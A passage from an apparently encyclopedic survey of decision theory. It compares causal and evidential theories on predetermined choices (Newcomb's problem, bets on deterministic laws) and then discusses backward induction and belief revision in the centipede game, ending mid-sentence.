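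Elga's argument does not apply to EDT, because EDT does not give the causal answer to the Newcomb problem, but another of Schwarz's cases does apply. In that case, the agent has strong evidence for both D and H, and must raise her hand to affirm that both are true or keep it down to deny it. Schwarz thinks that she should affirm what her evidence supports. But D and H together entail that she raises her hand. If we suppose that she keeps it down, at least one of them must be false, so her denial is certain to be correct. If we suppose that she raises it, her affirmation is only very probably correct. Any theory that evaluates acts by supposing them, including EDT, will therefore recommend denying what she firmly believes.

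This advice is easier to accept than the advice to deny D alone. Affirming both D and H is partly a claim about whether she will raise her hand, and she can make sure that denying the conjunction is right by keeping her hand down. It is still strange that she has no influence over the laws or the distant past, yet can guarantee that at least one of two statements about them is false.

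## Revised causal theories for predetermined choices

Causal theorists want to advise people to take both of Newcomb's boxes, to affirm well-supported laws, and to avoid Suzie's certain loss. CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals gives only the first piece of advice. Some causal theorists reply that the other two cases are not decisions. Others ignore outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible, or revise the account of what would have been true if the agent had acted differently. Only some of these replies give a value to an act that the agent is certain the past has ruled out.

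### Cases that may not be decisions

Sobel argued in 1988 that someone who thinks the past has settled their act cannot consistently think that two acts are open to them. On this view, decision theory makes no recommendation in such cases, so it cannot make a bad one. Sandgren and Williamson point out in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) that this argument would apply to every choice made by anyone who believes in determinism, including whether to carry an umbrella.

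In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce avoided this result by arguing that whether an agent faces a decision depends on how she describes the states. If the states are rain and dry weather, each allows both taking and leaving the umbrella, so the choice is a genuine decision. But the state "it will rain and the laws determine that I take the umbrella" allows only one act. Someone who uses only states like this is, in Joyce's words, engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". In Newcomb's problem the states can be whether the million is there, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. Suzie's payoffs depend on which bet the past determines, so she cannot leave that out of her states. Joyce therefore denies that she faces a decision.

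This view's implications for the bet on the laws are less clear. The deterministic theory D does not by itself entail which act the agent will perform. If the states are D and not-D, each allows both acts, and she should affirm D. But if she sets aside every state where her act is predetermined, she sets aside every state where D is true, and she should deny D.

Sandgren and Williamson don't see why a choice should stop being a decision because the agent cares whether the past determines her act. They also think that some of these cases call for advice, which the agent wouldn't get if they weren't decisions. Suppose a woman must take one of two bets, and the second pays $100 if the past determines that she takes it. If the past determines that she takes the first, she either loses $100 or wins $200, depending on a further fact about the past. She should take the second bet if she is almost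 certain that the first would lose, and the first if she is almost certain that it would win.

Another of their cases has three acts and three states, each of which rules out one act:

| | Rules out the first act | Rules out the second act | Rules out the third act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third act | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent has two acts available in every state, so this case is a decision even by Joyce's standard, and it can't be set aside as a non-decision like the others. The first act pays 100 only in the state in which the agent cannot perform it, yet CDT recommends that act if the agent is confident enough that this state obtains.

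The proposal also has odd results when the agent is unsure about determinism. Kment writes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Joyce then evaluates the acts on the assumption that nothing predetermines them. Kment imagines two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. He thinks any plausible extension of Joyce's reasoning will recommend the second bet, even to someone almost certain of determinism.

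### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson keep these cases as decisions and change how CDT handles them. In their main example, Simone is certain that the world is deterministic and 99 per cent sure of a proposition about the past. She can bet on it, winning a car worth $10,000 if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. But she also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws entail that she refuses the bet. CDT values accepting at

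0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

although she could win the car only if a law of nature failed. Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if I bet, I would win a car" is probably true. They think it is irrelevant to her choice, because betting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking.

Their Selective CDT first removes each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that the agent knows would violate the laws. For each act, it then raises the credences of the remaining hypotheses in proportion, so that they add up to 1. Finally, it calculates the act's expected utility from these new credences:

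U(A) = Σ P(K | not X) · u(A & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K,

where X is the proposition that one of the hypotheses removed for A is true. For Simone, accepting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth 0. For Suzie, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

These values match EDT's, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that they are relying on what an act is evidence for. They remove an outcome because of the agent's beliefs about what the laws allow, not merely because the act makes it unlikely. Someone who believes in determinism usually knows that some outcomes would break a law, but not which ones. Selective CDT then removes nothing and agrees with CDT, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson want. But it also agrees with CDT about the bet on the laws, because the agent does not know which act D determines, so with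 Lewis's counterfactuals she should still deny D.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the proposal avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and lets people deliberate while believing in determinism, but he doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes. The table of six states for Newcomb's problem, which separated predetermined choices from others, suggests why this is hard to guarantee. The agent knows that taking one box when predetermined to take both would break a law. If the agent is certain that its choice is predetermined, removing such outcomes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest gives EDT's values, which favour one box.

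Sandgren and Williamson can object to using those six states. When they discuss a similar argument of Ahmed's, they insist that the states be dependency hypotheses, which specify only how the outcomes the agent cares about depend on its acts. In Newcomb's problem, such a state need only specify whether the million is there. This objection works if the money depends on a prediction, but not in the version without a predictor, where the million goes to anyone predetermined to take one box. In that version, whether the million is there determines which act is predetermined, so even these coarser states produce outcomes that would break a law. Selective CDT removes those outcomes and recommends one box, although the usual causal argument still favours both.

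The theory also needs a rule for how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break a law before she ignores it. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that the proposition about the past determines her bet in the way described. If she must be certain, she ignores nothing and takes Bet 1, but if high confidence is enough, she takes Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a rule that depends on what she knows. They do not choose among these rules, but they defend requiring certainty against the complaint that a tiny change in credence should not change the advice. Their defence is that winning $10 on Bet 1 is impossible if she is certain, but merely unlikely if she has the slightest doubt. They add that even a credence of 1 might not be enough, because a lawful outcome could have probability zero, as a fair coin's landing heads forever does.

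### Keeping the laws fixed

Selective CDT does not help with the bet on the laws, because the problem there comes from Lewis's counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren, who also developed Selective CDT, address that problem in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). They propose that the dependency hypotheses should be just D and not-D. Affirming D wins if D is true and denying it wins if D is false, so with a credence of 0.99 in D, affirming is worth 0.99 and denying is worth 0.01.

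To use these hypotheses, Williamson and Sandgren need "if I denied D, I would be right" to be true only when D is false. On Lewis's account, where a small miracle allows the agent to act differently, it is also true when D is true and the agent is going to affirm it. Dorr's account keeps the laws fixed and lets the past differ, but Williamson and Sandgren reject it because it leads to bad choices in a similar bet on the past. They want the closest world where the agent acts differently to have the same laws and the same past as ours.

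No possible world fits that description if D is true, so they use an impossible one. Following the philosopher Daniel Nolan, they allow a world where the past and the laws entail that the agent affirms D, but she denies it. If contradictions did not make a world less similar to ours, any counterfactual could be made true by adding its consequent to every world where its antecedent holds. They therefore count a world as less similar to ours the more impossible facts it contains. For example, a world like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is closer than one where every proposition is true. The rule also excludes worlds where the agent both affirms and denies D, since these contain more contradictions than the case requires.

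An impossible world can have a utility because utility depends on which outcome occurs there. In the world where D is true and the agent denies it, she is wrong, which is worth 0. She need not give such worlds any credence because their weight comes, as with imaging, from her credence in the possible worlds she starts from. In Newcomb's problem, Solomon's contradictory combinations get the same values as they did with small miracles, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

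The drawback is that one can no longer draw conclusions by combining everything that would be true if the agent acted differently. In the impossible world, the past and the laws are as they actually are and entail that she affirms D, but we must not conclude that she affirms it. Schwarz considered a similar proposal in 2014 and was uneasy about it, partly because he did not see how to value an act whose consequences cannot be combined. This restriction is harmless in the bet on the laws, where the utility depends only on whether she was right. It could matter more to someone who cares about a combination of facts.

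Williamson and Sandgren offer an alternative that avoids impossible worlds. A scientist who bets on a theory D is presumably betting that D is true of the actual world. If she had acted differently, a small miracle would have occurred, but it would still be true that this world obeys D. The bet then pays according to whether D is actually true, and she should affirm D. This approach requires her to have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a proposition that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. It also does not cover a bet on whether D would hold in whatever world resulted from her choice. Williamson and Sandgren deny that such a bet is a genuine decision, because her choice would affect how outcomes depend on her choice.

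Neither version helps Suzie. Bet 1 still pays $9 more whether or not the proposition about the past is true. Law-abiding CDT also has trouble if a physicist tells the agent in the bet on the laws that D determines that she will not affirm it. She still has a high credence in D, so the theory recommends affirming D, although she knows that she could not be right if she did. Another example is a bet that loses $10 if the agent actually takes it and wins $100 if the agent actually does not. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it will decline values taking the bet at

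0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89

and so should take it, although anyone who takes it loses.

Williamson and Sandgren accept these as counterexamples and combine law-abiding CDT with the selective rule. In the physicist's case, the outcome where the agent affirms D and is right would break a law, so it no longer counts. Affirming D is then worth 0, and denying it is worth 0.01 if her credence in D is 0.99. The combined theory makes good recommendations in all of these cases, but the selective rule and the impossible worlds serve unrelated purposes, and Kment objects that the solution is not unified.

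### Giving up an inference instead

Gallow also holds the past and the laws fixed, but he changes the reasoning about counterfactuals and does not need impossible worlds as alternatives. Suppose the agent takes the $5 in a deterministic world. Gallow thinks that if it had taken the $10, there would have been no miracle, and also that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Together, the laws and the initial conditions entail that it takes the $5. He avoids concluding that it would have taken the $5 if it had taken the $10 by rejecting this principle:

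If P were true, Q would be true. If P were true, R would be true. Q and R together entail S. Therefore, if P were true, S would be true.

His reason comes from causal models, where he evaluates a counterfactual by changing the act in a correct model and holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. The variables in a correct model must be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible. A correct model can therefore include the agent's choice with either the initial conditions or whether a miracle occurs, but not all three, because the agent cannot take the $10 given the actual initial conditions and no miracle. So each counterfactual is true in its own model, but no correct model combines them.

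Gallow has other reasons for requiring distinct variables. Suppose someone wins money if a die lands on 5, and a model treats its landing high and its landing odd as separate causes of the win. We would then have to say either that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it had not landed odd. Neither seems right, and the requirement excludes this model.

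He also has to show that the choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs. On his test, it has this influence only if each choice, perhaps together with other variables, settles whether a miracle occurs across all the worlds that are not too different from ours. Suppose first that other worlds near ours contain small miracles, as Lewis thought. The agent takes the $5 in the actual world, where no miracle occurs, and also in nearby worlds where a miracle makes it take the note slightly differently. Taking the $5 therefore does not settle whether a miracle occurs. Now suppose that nearby worlds differ slightly in their distant past and contain no miracles. Then no miracle occurs whichever note the agent takes. The choice has no influence on either account, and a similar argument applies to the initial conditions.

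In one of Gallow's cases, an agent who is certain that there are no miracles chooses between two bets. The first pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is, and the second pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. On Lewis's account, CDT recommends the second bet, because whichever bet the agent takes, there would have been a miracle if the agent had taken the other. Gallow's account recommends the first, because it is worth $10 and the second is worth $1. A bet with the same payoffs on known initial conditions is a problem for Dorr's account, and Gallow's account recommends the first bet there too. By the same reasoning, it recommends affirming D when one's evidence supports D. It also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction does not depend on the choice.

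Gallow's semantics does not imply that Suzie should take Bet 2, because it holds the distant past fixed. But it does not settle Schwarz's case, in which the agent must affirm or deny that D and H are both true, and together they entail that she raises her hand. Whether both are true is therefore not distinct from whether she raises her hand, so no correct model can relate the two. On Gallow's account, her act has well-defined consequences for D and for H separately but not for their conjunction, so the account does not determine whether she should deny that both are true. Gallow says it is unclear how, or whether, to extend the semantics to such cases.

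Both law-abiding CDT and Gallow's version reject the first step of Elga's proof. Elga reasoned that D is no more probable than H on the supposition that the agent raises her hand, because D and her raising it together entail H. With impossible worlds, one can suppose that she raises her hand and D is true while H is false. On Gallow's account, D and H each keep their original probability because neither depends on her choice. Supposing an act then no longer produces an ordinary probability function, though Elga's argument assumed that it does.

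### Letting the supposition vary between decisions

Elga also assumed that a causal theorist must use the same probabilities for a supposed act in both of his cases. Calum McNamara rejects this assumption in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, arguing that CDT should take account of how counterfactuals change with context. For example, a causal theorist could hold D fixed when betting on the laws and H fixed in the Newcomb problem about the past, which gives the answers she wants in both. A single decision with money at stake on both D and H would be a hard test for this approach, since the agent would have to evaluate her acts in one context.

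Melissa Fusco's reply to Elga, *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects the same assumption for another reason. Fusco treats the laws as predictors of the act, so an agent's credences about the past and the laws change as she leans towards one act or the other. The agent may lean differently in the two decisions, so the probabilities she uses when supposing an act may differ too. But this difference cannot make affirming D the better act if she also uses Lewis's counterfactuals. Suppose her credence in D is 0.99 and her credence that she will affirm D, given that it is true, is a. Affirming is then worth 0.99a and denying is worth 0.99a + 0.01, so denying is better whichever way she leans.

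### Kment's weighted average

Kment thinks these problems arise when CDT considers worlds that differ from the actual one in facts outside the agent's influence. These facts include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the past. He holds that an agent who is certain of such a fact should stay certain of it when supposing any act. Suzie is certain that she takes Bet 2 if and only if the past determines that she does. She should keep that belief when she supposes taking either bet, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

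When the agent does not know these facts, Kment imagines an adviser who does, much like Pruss's Fred. The adviser can assign a value to an act only if the facts are compatible with it. Pruss inferred that under determinism the agent is trying to estimate a number that does not exist. Kment has the agent estimate the number on the assumption that it exists. An act's value is then the value the agent expects the adviser to assign it, given that the act is compatible with everything the agent cannot influence.

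For the cases Kment considers, one can also write this as an average of an evidential and a causal value. Let Det mean that the facts outside the agent's influence settle whether it does A, and let C mean that those facts are compatible with A. Then

U(A) = P(Det | C) · V(A given Det) + P(not Det | C) · U₀(A given not Det)

where V is EDT's value and U₀ is the value from Stalnaker's formula. The weights are credences given C, so they may differ from the agent's plain credences and from one act to another.

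Kment works through a version of the bet on the laws with three blackboards. A random device has chosen which board carries the true message, and the agent knows the chances:

| Message | Credence | Allows affirming D | Allows denying D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true, and the past determines that she denies it | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| D is true, and the past determines that she affirms it | 0.1 | Yes | No |
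| D is false, and her act is not predetermined | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

Being right is worth 1. To evaluate affirming D, she sets aside the first message. The second then has a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and the third has a probability of 3/4. If her act is predetermined, EDT gives affirming a value of 1, because she affirms only if D is true. If it is not predetermined, D is false and affirming is worth 0. So

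U(affirm) = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4

To evaluate denying D, she sets aside the second message. The first then has a probability of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and

U(deny) = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

Kment therefore recommends denying D, although her credence in D is 0.7. Other theories give different values for the same case:

| Theory | Affirming D | Denying D |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, if she affirms with a chance of 1/7 when D is false | 0.7 | 0.3 |
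| Law-abiding CDT | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Kment | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Kment finds his verdict plausible on reflection. Most of the agent's confidence in D is confidence in a message that rules out affirming D, so he thinks that part should not count in favour of affirming. Some people will still think that she should bet on the theory she believes. The disagreement disappears in the ordinary bet on the laws, where a credence of 0.99 in D is divided evenly between the two acts. Affirming is then worth 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98, and denying is worth about 0.02.

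Kment's advice about Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent thinks its choice is predetermined. Suppose the two predictions are equally likely and the predictor is 99 per cent reliable:

| Credence that the choice is predetermined | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | about $502,500 | about $498,500 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Taking one box becomes the better choice at a credence of about 0.2 per cent that the past and the laws settle what the agent will do, as it did when Solomon's agent scaled up the remaining states. Few people can be sure enough that their choices are not settled in this way to fall below that figure, so Kment's theory recommends one box to most agents, although CDT was designed to defend taking both. Kment accepts this and restricts the principle behind the usual argument for both boxes. On his version, an act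 that has a better outcome in every state is certain to be better only if each state has the same probability whichever act is assumed to be possible.

Another objection is that the advice changes too suddenly. If the agent is certain that the past gives its eventual choice a chance of 0.9999 but does not determine it, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If it is certain that the past determines the choice, taking one box is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences also change suddenly. In the first case, both acts are possible, so the agent learns nothing about the prediction by assuming that one of them is possible. In the second, only the act the agent will perform is possible, so by assuming that an act is possible, the agent can infer that it will perform that act, and so what the prediction probably was. This explains the sudden change in advice, but someone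 who finds that change unreasonable could take it as a reason not to evaluate acts on the assumption that they are possible.

Kment supports his theory with a case that Selective CDT seems to get wrong. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. Let Q be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that the agent takes the second of two bets. The first bet pays $1 if Q is true or the coin landed heads. The second pays $1 if Q is true and the coin landed tails. If the agent takes the first, Q is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, and the bet is worth 40 cents. If she takes the second, Q is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, and the bet is worth 60 cents. According to Kment, Selective CDT ignores nothing here, because it is possible to win or lose either bet without breaking a law. It therefore recommends the first bet, which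 wins in more combinations of Q's truth value and the coin's result. Sandgren and Williamson's formula, which removes dependency hypotheses instead, gives different values but the same recommendation. With a credence of one half in Q, the first bet is worth about 57 cents and the second about 43.

Neither Kment's rule nor Selective CDT can correct an agent that is certain that the past and the laws will make it take the $5. Kment's rule evaluates taking the $10 conditional on that act being compatible with the past and the laws. The agent gives that condition probability zero, so the ratio formula leaves the value undefined. Basic conditional probabilities could supply a value, but the agent would again have to decide which of its beliefs to give up. Selective CDT permits an act only if at least one dependency hypothesis remains after the removals. None remains for taking the $10, so the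 agent must take the $5. By contrast, a theory that holds the past and the laws fixed while supposing the act assigns a value of 10 to taking the $10, even if the agent is certain that it will never take it.

The table below compares the theories. Its entries for the bet on the laws apply when the agent's credence in D is high and divided evenly between the two acts, and its entries for Newcomb's problem apply when the money depends on a prediction.

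| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Bet on the laws | Suzie's bet | Value of the $10 if the agent is certain it is predetermined to take the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with the ratio formula | One box | Affirm D | Bet 2 | Undefined |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals and Stalnaker's formula | Both boxes | Deny D | Bet 1 | 10 |
| Joyce | Both boxes | Depends on the states used | No decision, or Bet 1 if she is unsure of determinism | No decision |
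| Selective CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | Both boxes, though Solomon has doubts | Deny D | Bet 2 | None, and taking it is not permitted |
| Law-abiding CDT | Both boxes | Affirm D | Bet 1 | 10 |
| Law-abiding and Selective CDT combined | Both boxes, with the same doubts | Affirm D | Bet 2 | None, and taking it is not permitted |
| CDT with Gallow's counterfactuals | Both boxes | Affirm D | Bet 1 | 10 |
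| Kment | One box, unless predetermination is very unlikely | Affirm D | Bet 2 | Undefined |

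## Moves that rational players never make

In a game, the consequences of a move include the other players' responses. If everyone is certain that a player will not make a particular move, its consequences depend on how the others would respond to something they have ruled out. The standard example is the centipede game, which Rosenthal (1981) introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. In a short version, player 1 makes the first and third moves and player 2 makes the second. At each move, the player can either continue or end the game.

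| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at the third move | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 continues at the third move | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At the third move, player 1 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so she stops. Player 2 expects this, so at the second move he stops to get 2 rather than 1. Player 1 expects that, so at the first move she stops to get 1 rather than 0, although both players would be better off if the game ended at the third move.

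This argument assumes that rationality is common knowledge: both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. (Levi objects that this makes each player certain of her own present choice.) Player 2 is then certain that player 1 will stop at the first move. But the argument depends on what he would do if she continued, and that depends on

q = P(she continues at the third move | she continued at the first).

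Let q be the probability, for player 2, that player 1 continues at the third move given that she continued at the first. If he was certain that she would stop at the first move, the ratio formula for conditional probability gives q = 0/0, which is undefined. His choice depends on q, because continuing is worth 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to him and stopping is worth 2, so he continues if q is above 1/3. If he does, player 1 can stop at the third move and get 3, whereas she would have got 1 by stopping at the first move, as backward induction recommends.

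The value of q depends on how player 2 explains his surprise:

| What he concludes when she continues | q | Value to him of continuing | What she gets if she plans to stop at the third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slipped once and will choose well next time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She is rational but expected him to continue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She is choosing at random | 1/2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| She always continues, whatever the payoffs | 1 | 4 | 3 |

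An ordered list of probability functions can represent any of these conclusions, but it does not determine which one player 2 should draw. Rosenthal thought that each player should treat such a game as a one-person decision, assigning a subjective probability to every later choice. On his view, player 1 should continue if 3p is above 1, where p is her probability that player 2 would continue. But to estimate p, she has to judge how player 2 would interpret a move he was sure she would not make.

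### Binmore's criticism

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore elaborates a criticism he first made in 1987. A rational player keeps to the moves that backward induction prescribes because of what would happen if she did not. But departing from them would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence when planning their responses. Binmore concludes that any adequate model of a player must cover irrational as well as rational behaviour.

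Causal decision theory does not remove this difficulty. When player 1 supposes that she continues, she can hold her own rationality fixed, as Pruss's agent could when it supposed that it loaded the coin. But player 2 would see her continue, and his conclusions would be an effect of her move. She therefore cannot hold his beliefs fixed the way she could hold fixed the contents of a box filled before she moved.

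Binmore argues that this matters even though player 1 stops at once. His argument uses Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. The backward-induction strategies are one equilibrium of the game. In another, player 1 stops at once, but player 2 would continue with probability 1/3 if he had the chance. Player 1 would then expect 3 × 1/3 = 1 from continuing, the same as she gets by stopping. If q is also 1/3, player 2 would get 2 on average either way, so he is willing to randomise. An observer would see the same play in both equilibria, but in the second it would also be rational for player 1 to continue. Binmore thinks that this second equilibrium is the one of interest, and that common knowledge of rationality gives no reason to reject it.

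### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann took the opposite view, proving in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where every player sees all earlier moves, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. The dispute is about what the theorem's assumptions mean, not about its mathematics. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, checked a proof of it with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step.

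In Aumann's model, each possible state specifies a complete strategy for every player, including what she would do at points that play never reaches. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that each player's knowledge divides the states into groups, and that she knows which group contains the actual state but not which state it is. She knows a proposition if it is true in every state in that group. Since the group includes the actual state, no player can know something false.

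A player is rational at a decision point unless she knows of another strategy that would have given her more from that point on. The 1995 theorem assumes common knowledge of what Aumann calls substantive rationality, or rationality at every decision point, including those the player knows that play will not reach. Material rationality is weaker and covers only the points that play reaches. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proves that common knowledge of material rationality guarantees the backward-induction outcome in centipede games like this one, although it does not do so in every game.

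Aumann's argument for the three-move game assumes common knowledge that both players choose rationally wherever play goes. If play could reach the third move, Player 1 would stop there. Player 2 would know this when he moved, so by continuing he would knowingly give up 2 for 1, which a rational player would not do. So play cannot get past the second move. Player 1 knows that too, so by continuing she would knowingly give up 1 for 0. Play therefore cannot get past the first move. In general, if some move is the last that play can reach, the player who moves before it should already have stopped. Aumann points out that this argument avoids asking what players would do after an irrational move.

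The argument relies on what player 2 knows when he moves, which can differ from what he knew at the start. In an example of Aumann's, adapted to these payoffs, player 1 plans either to continue and then stop, or to stop at once while foolishly intending to continue at the third move if play got there. Player 2 doesn't know which plan she has, and he continues. Judged by what he knew at the start, his choice is rational, because against the second plan continuing would be worth 4 to him. But play reaches him only if she has the first plan, and then continuing is worth 1, so once he sees her continue, he knows he should stop.

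Binmore accepts that such proofs are valid but finds it suspicious that they never mention what player 1 believes would happen if she continued. If she thought it likely enough that player 2 would continue too, stopping would be a mistake. Binmore complains that Aumann's definition of rationality ignores this. His complaint seems too strong, because the definition compares her payoff with what her other strategies would have earned against player 2's strategy, which specifies what he would do if she continued. If she knew that he would continue, her stopping would count as irrational, and there would be no common knowledge of rationality. So the theorem's assumption already restricts what she can know about a move that is never reached, though it doesn't explain how player 2 would come to make that move.

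It also matters that the assumption is about knowledge, which Aumann warns means absolute certainty here, not just belief with probability 1. If player 2 only gives probability 1 to player 1's rationality, he can be wrong, and he can change his mind when she continues. Suppose that he would then set q above 1/3, and that she knows this. She can continue, let him continue, and stop with 3. Both players have chosen rationally given their beliefs, even though he began with probability 1 that she would stop at once. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, similarly finds that true common belief in rationality before the game starts does not imply backward induction. His proof needs a further condition he calls "forward belief".

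If player 2 knew that she knew how he would react, he would expect her to continue and then stop. Her first move would no longer surprise him, and he would stop. She therefore gains 3 only if he fails to anticipate her, which Aumann's theorem rules out by assumption. According to Spohn, Aumann granted that common knowledge of rationality is "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice".

### Stalnaker's reply and Halpern's explanation

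In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern describes a round table at a 1998 conference on rationality and knowledge. Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Although they seemed to be using the same definitions, Halpern shows that both were right.

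The centipede game is a poor example here because Aumann's 1998 theorem already settles its outcome. A better example is another three-move game, in which the two players always receive equal amounts. They get 5 each if player 1 stops at the first move and 4 each if player 2 stops at the second. At the third move, they get nothing if player 1 stops and 10 each if she continues. By backward induction, both players always continue and get 10 each.

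Suppose instead that player 1 plans to stop at once. If she continued, player 2 would think she had blundered and was more than 60 per cent likely to blunder again by stopping at the third move. Continuing would then be worth less than 4 to him, so he would stop. Player 1 knows this, so she expects only 4 from continuing and is right to stop for 5. If play reached the third move, she would continue, which is also right. Each player would choose rationally at every point, and all of this can be common knowledge, yet they get 5 each instead of 10.

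Player 2 knows at the start that player 1 would continue at the third move, but he may or may not still believe this if she made a move he did not expect. To represent what he would believe, Halpern uses a function that picks out, for each state and each decision point, the state that would obtain if play reached that point. This state resembles the nearest world in Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals. Aumann's theorem follows if, in the state picked out, the player considers no strategies possible for the rest of the game that he did not consider possible before. Player 2 must then still believe that player 1 would continue at the third move, so he continues, and player 1 should continue too. Without this condition, his beliefs about her later choices can change, and Stalnaker's theorem follows.

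Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, concludes that the rationality of a choice depends on both the player's current beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. His reading seems more natural when "if she continued" describes something that player 2 would see and have to make sense of. Aumann's reading suits a player who treats every move as a separate problem. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, work in Aumann's framework but give each decision point to a different agent. They show that backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later decision points, but does not require this for earlier ones. Player 2 can easily trust whoever makes the third move, despite the first, if a different person made the first, but needs some reason to expect better of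 her if she made both. *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998) describes the standard objection to backward induction similarly, as a doubt that players would keep their confidence in each other even at points that only irrational play can reach.

### Ways of explaining a surprising move

In the centipede game, if player 1 continues at the first move, player 2 need not conclude that she is irrational. If she thought he would probably continue, it was sensible for her to plan to continue once and then stop at the third move. Planning to continue twice could never be best for her, because at the third move she gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by continuing. So if he is to keep believing that she is rational, he should infer that she misjudged him and will stop at the third move. This makes q zero, so he stops. If she expects him to reason this way, she stops at the first move.

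Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) call the attitude behind this reasoning strong belief. Roughly, a player strongly believes something if he keeps believing it until what he has seen rules it out. They use strong belief to give sufficient conditions for the backward-induction outcome in games of this kind without payoff ties. Their argument answers Binmore's objection while accepting, as he does, that a move can be evidence about the person who made it. Player 2 keeps his belief that player 1 is rational and gives up his certainty that she expected him to stop, whereas Binmore's player 2 does the reverse.

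In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, Perea (2004) has players revise their beliefs about each other's preferences as little as possible, while always believing that their opponents are following optimal strategies. For example, player 2 could decide that player 1 does not care about the 1 she gave up but still prefers 3 to 2. He would then stop. If he decided that she was generous and liked the ending where he gets 4, he would set q at 1 and continue. Perea proves that requiring minimal change leads to backward induction. In *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, Asheim (1999) assumes common certainty that the players' preferences are consistent, instead of common certainty that their choices are rational. An unexpected choice threatens that assumption less, since someone with consistent preferences can still choose a move by mistake.

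Under these rules, players can take surprises seriously and still reason by backward induction. But each rule is an extra assumption about how people revise their beliefs, and player 2 can think that some people simply like to continue without violating any law of probability. In the version of his paper published in 1997, Binmore concluded that how to read the counterfactuals depends on context that the formal models leave out. If the players are chess masters, misjudgement is a better explanation of an unexpected move than incompetence, but it may not be if they are playing for the first time.

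### Perfect players and nearly perfect players

In 1998, Skyrms treated utilities as only a summary of what a player chooses. In what he called the classical model, this summary is exact. If player 1's utilities at the third move are 3 for stopping and 2 for continuing, she stops, and anyone who continued would have different utilities. Backward induction in this model is a valid deduction from the payoffs and does not use subjunctive conditionals such as "if a player with these utilities were to choose the worse option". These conditionals do not even make sense in the classical model, because no such player is possible.

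Skyrms's second model treats perfect players as a limit of real players, who make small errors. It then makes sense to ask what would happen if player 1 continued, because some players do. But backward induction is valid in this model only under special assumptions.

A calculation shows what sort of assumption it needs. Suppose that a small fraction f of the people who play as player 1 always continue, whatever the payoffs, and the rest are rational. If every rational player stopped at once, anyone who continued would have to be one of the others. Player 2 would then continue, and the rational players would do better to continue too. If every rational player continued at the first move, q would be only f, player 2 would stop, and they should have stopped. In equilibrium, each rational player continues at the first move with a small probability x that makes q exactly 1/3:

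f / [f + (1 − f)x] = 1/3, so x = 2f / (1 − f).

Player 2 then continues with probability 1/3, which makes the rational players indifferent. If f is 1 per cent, x is about 2 per cent. As f shrinks to zero, x does too, but player 2's probability of continuing stays at 1/3. The limit is the second of the two equilibria, which Binmore prefers. This supports his claim that there need be no sharp break between perfect and slightly imperfect common knowledge of rationality. He adds that game theorists then don't need to protect their theorems from experiments by saying that the theorems don't apply to real people.

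The result changes if most errors are isolated slips. Let rational players intend to stop, but continue by accident with probability s at each move, independently. Then
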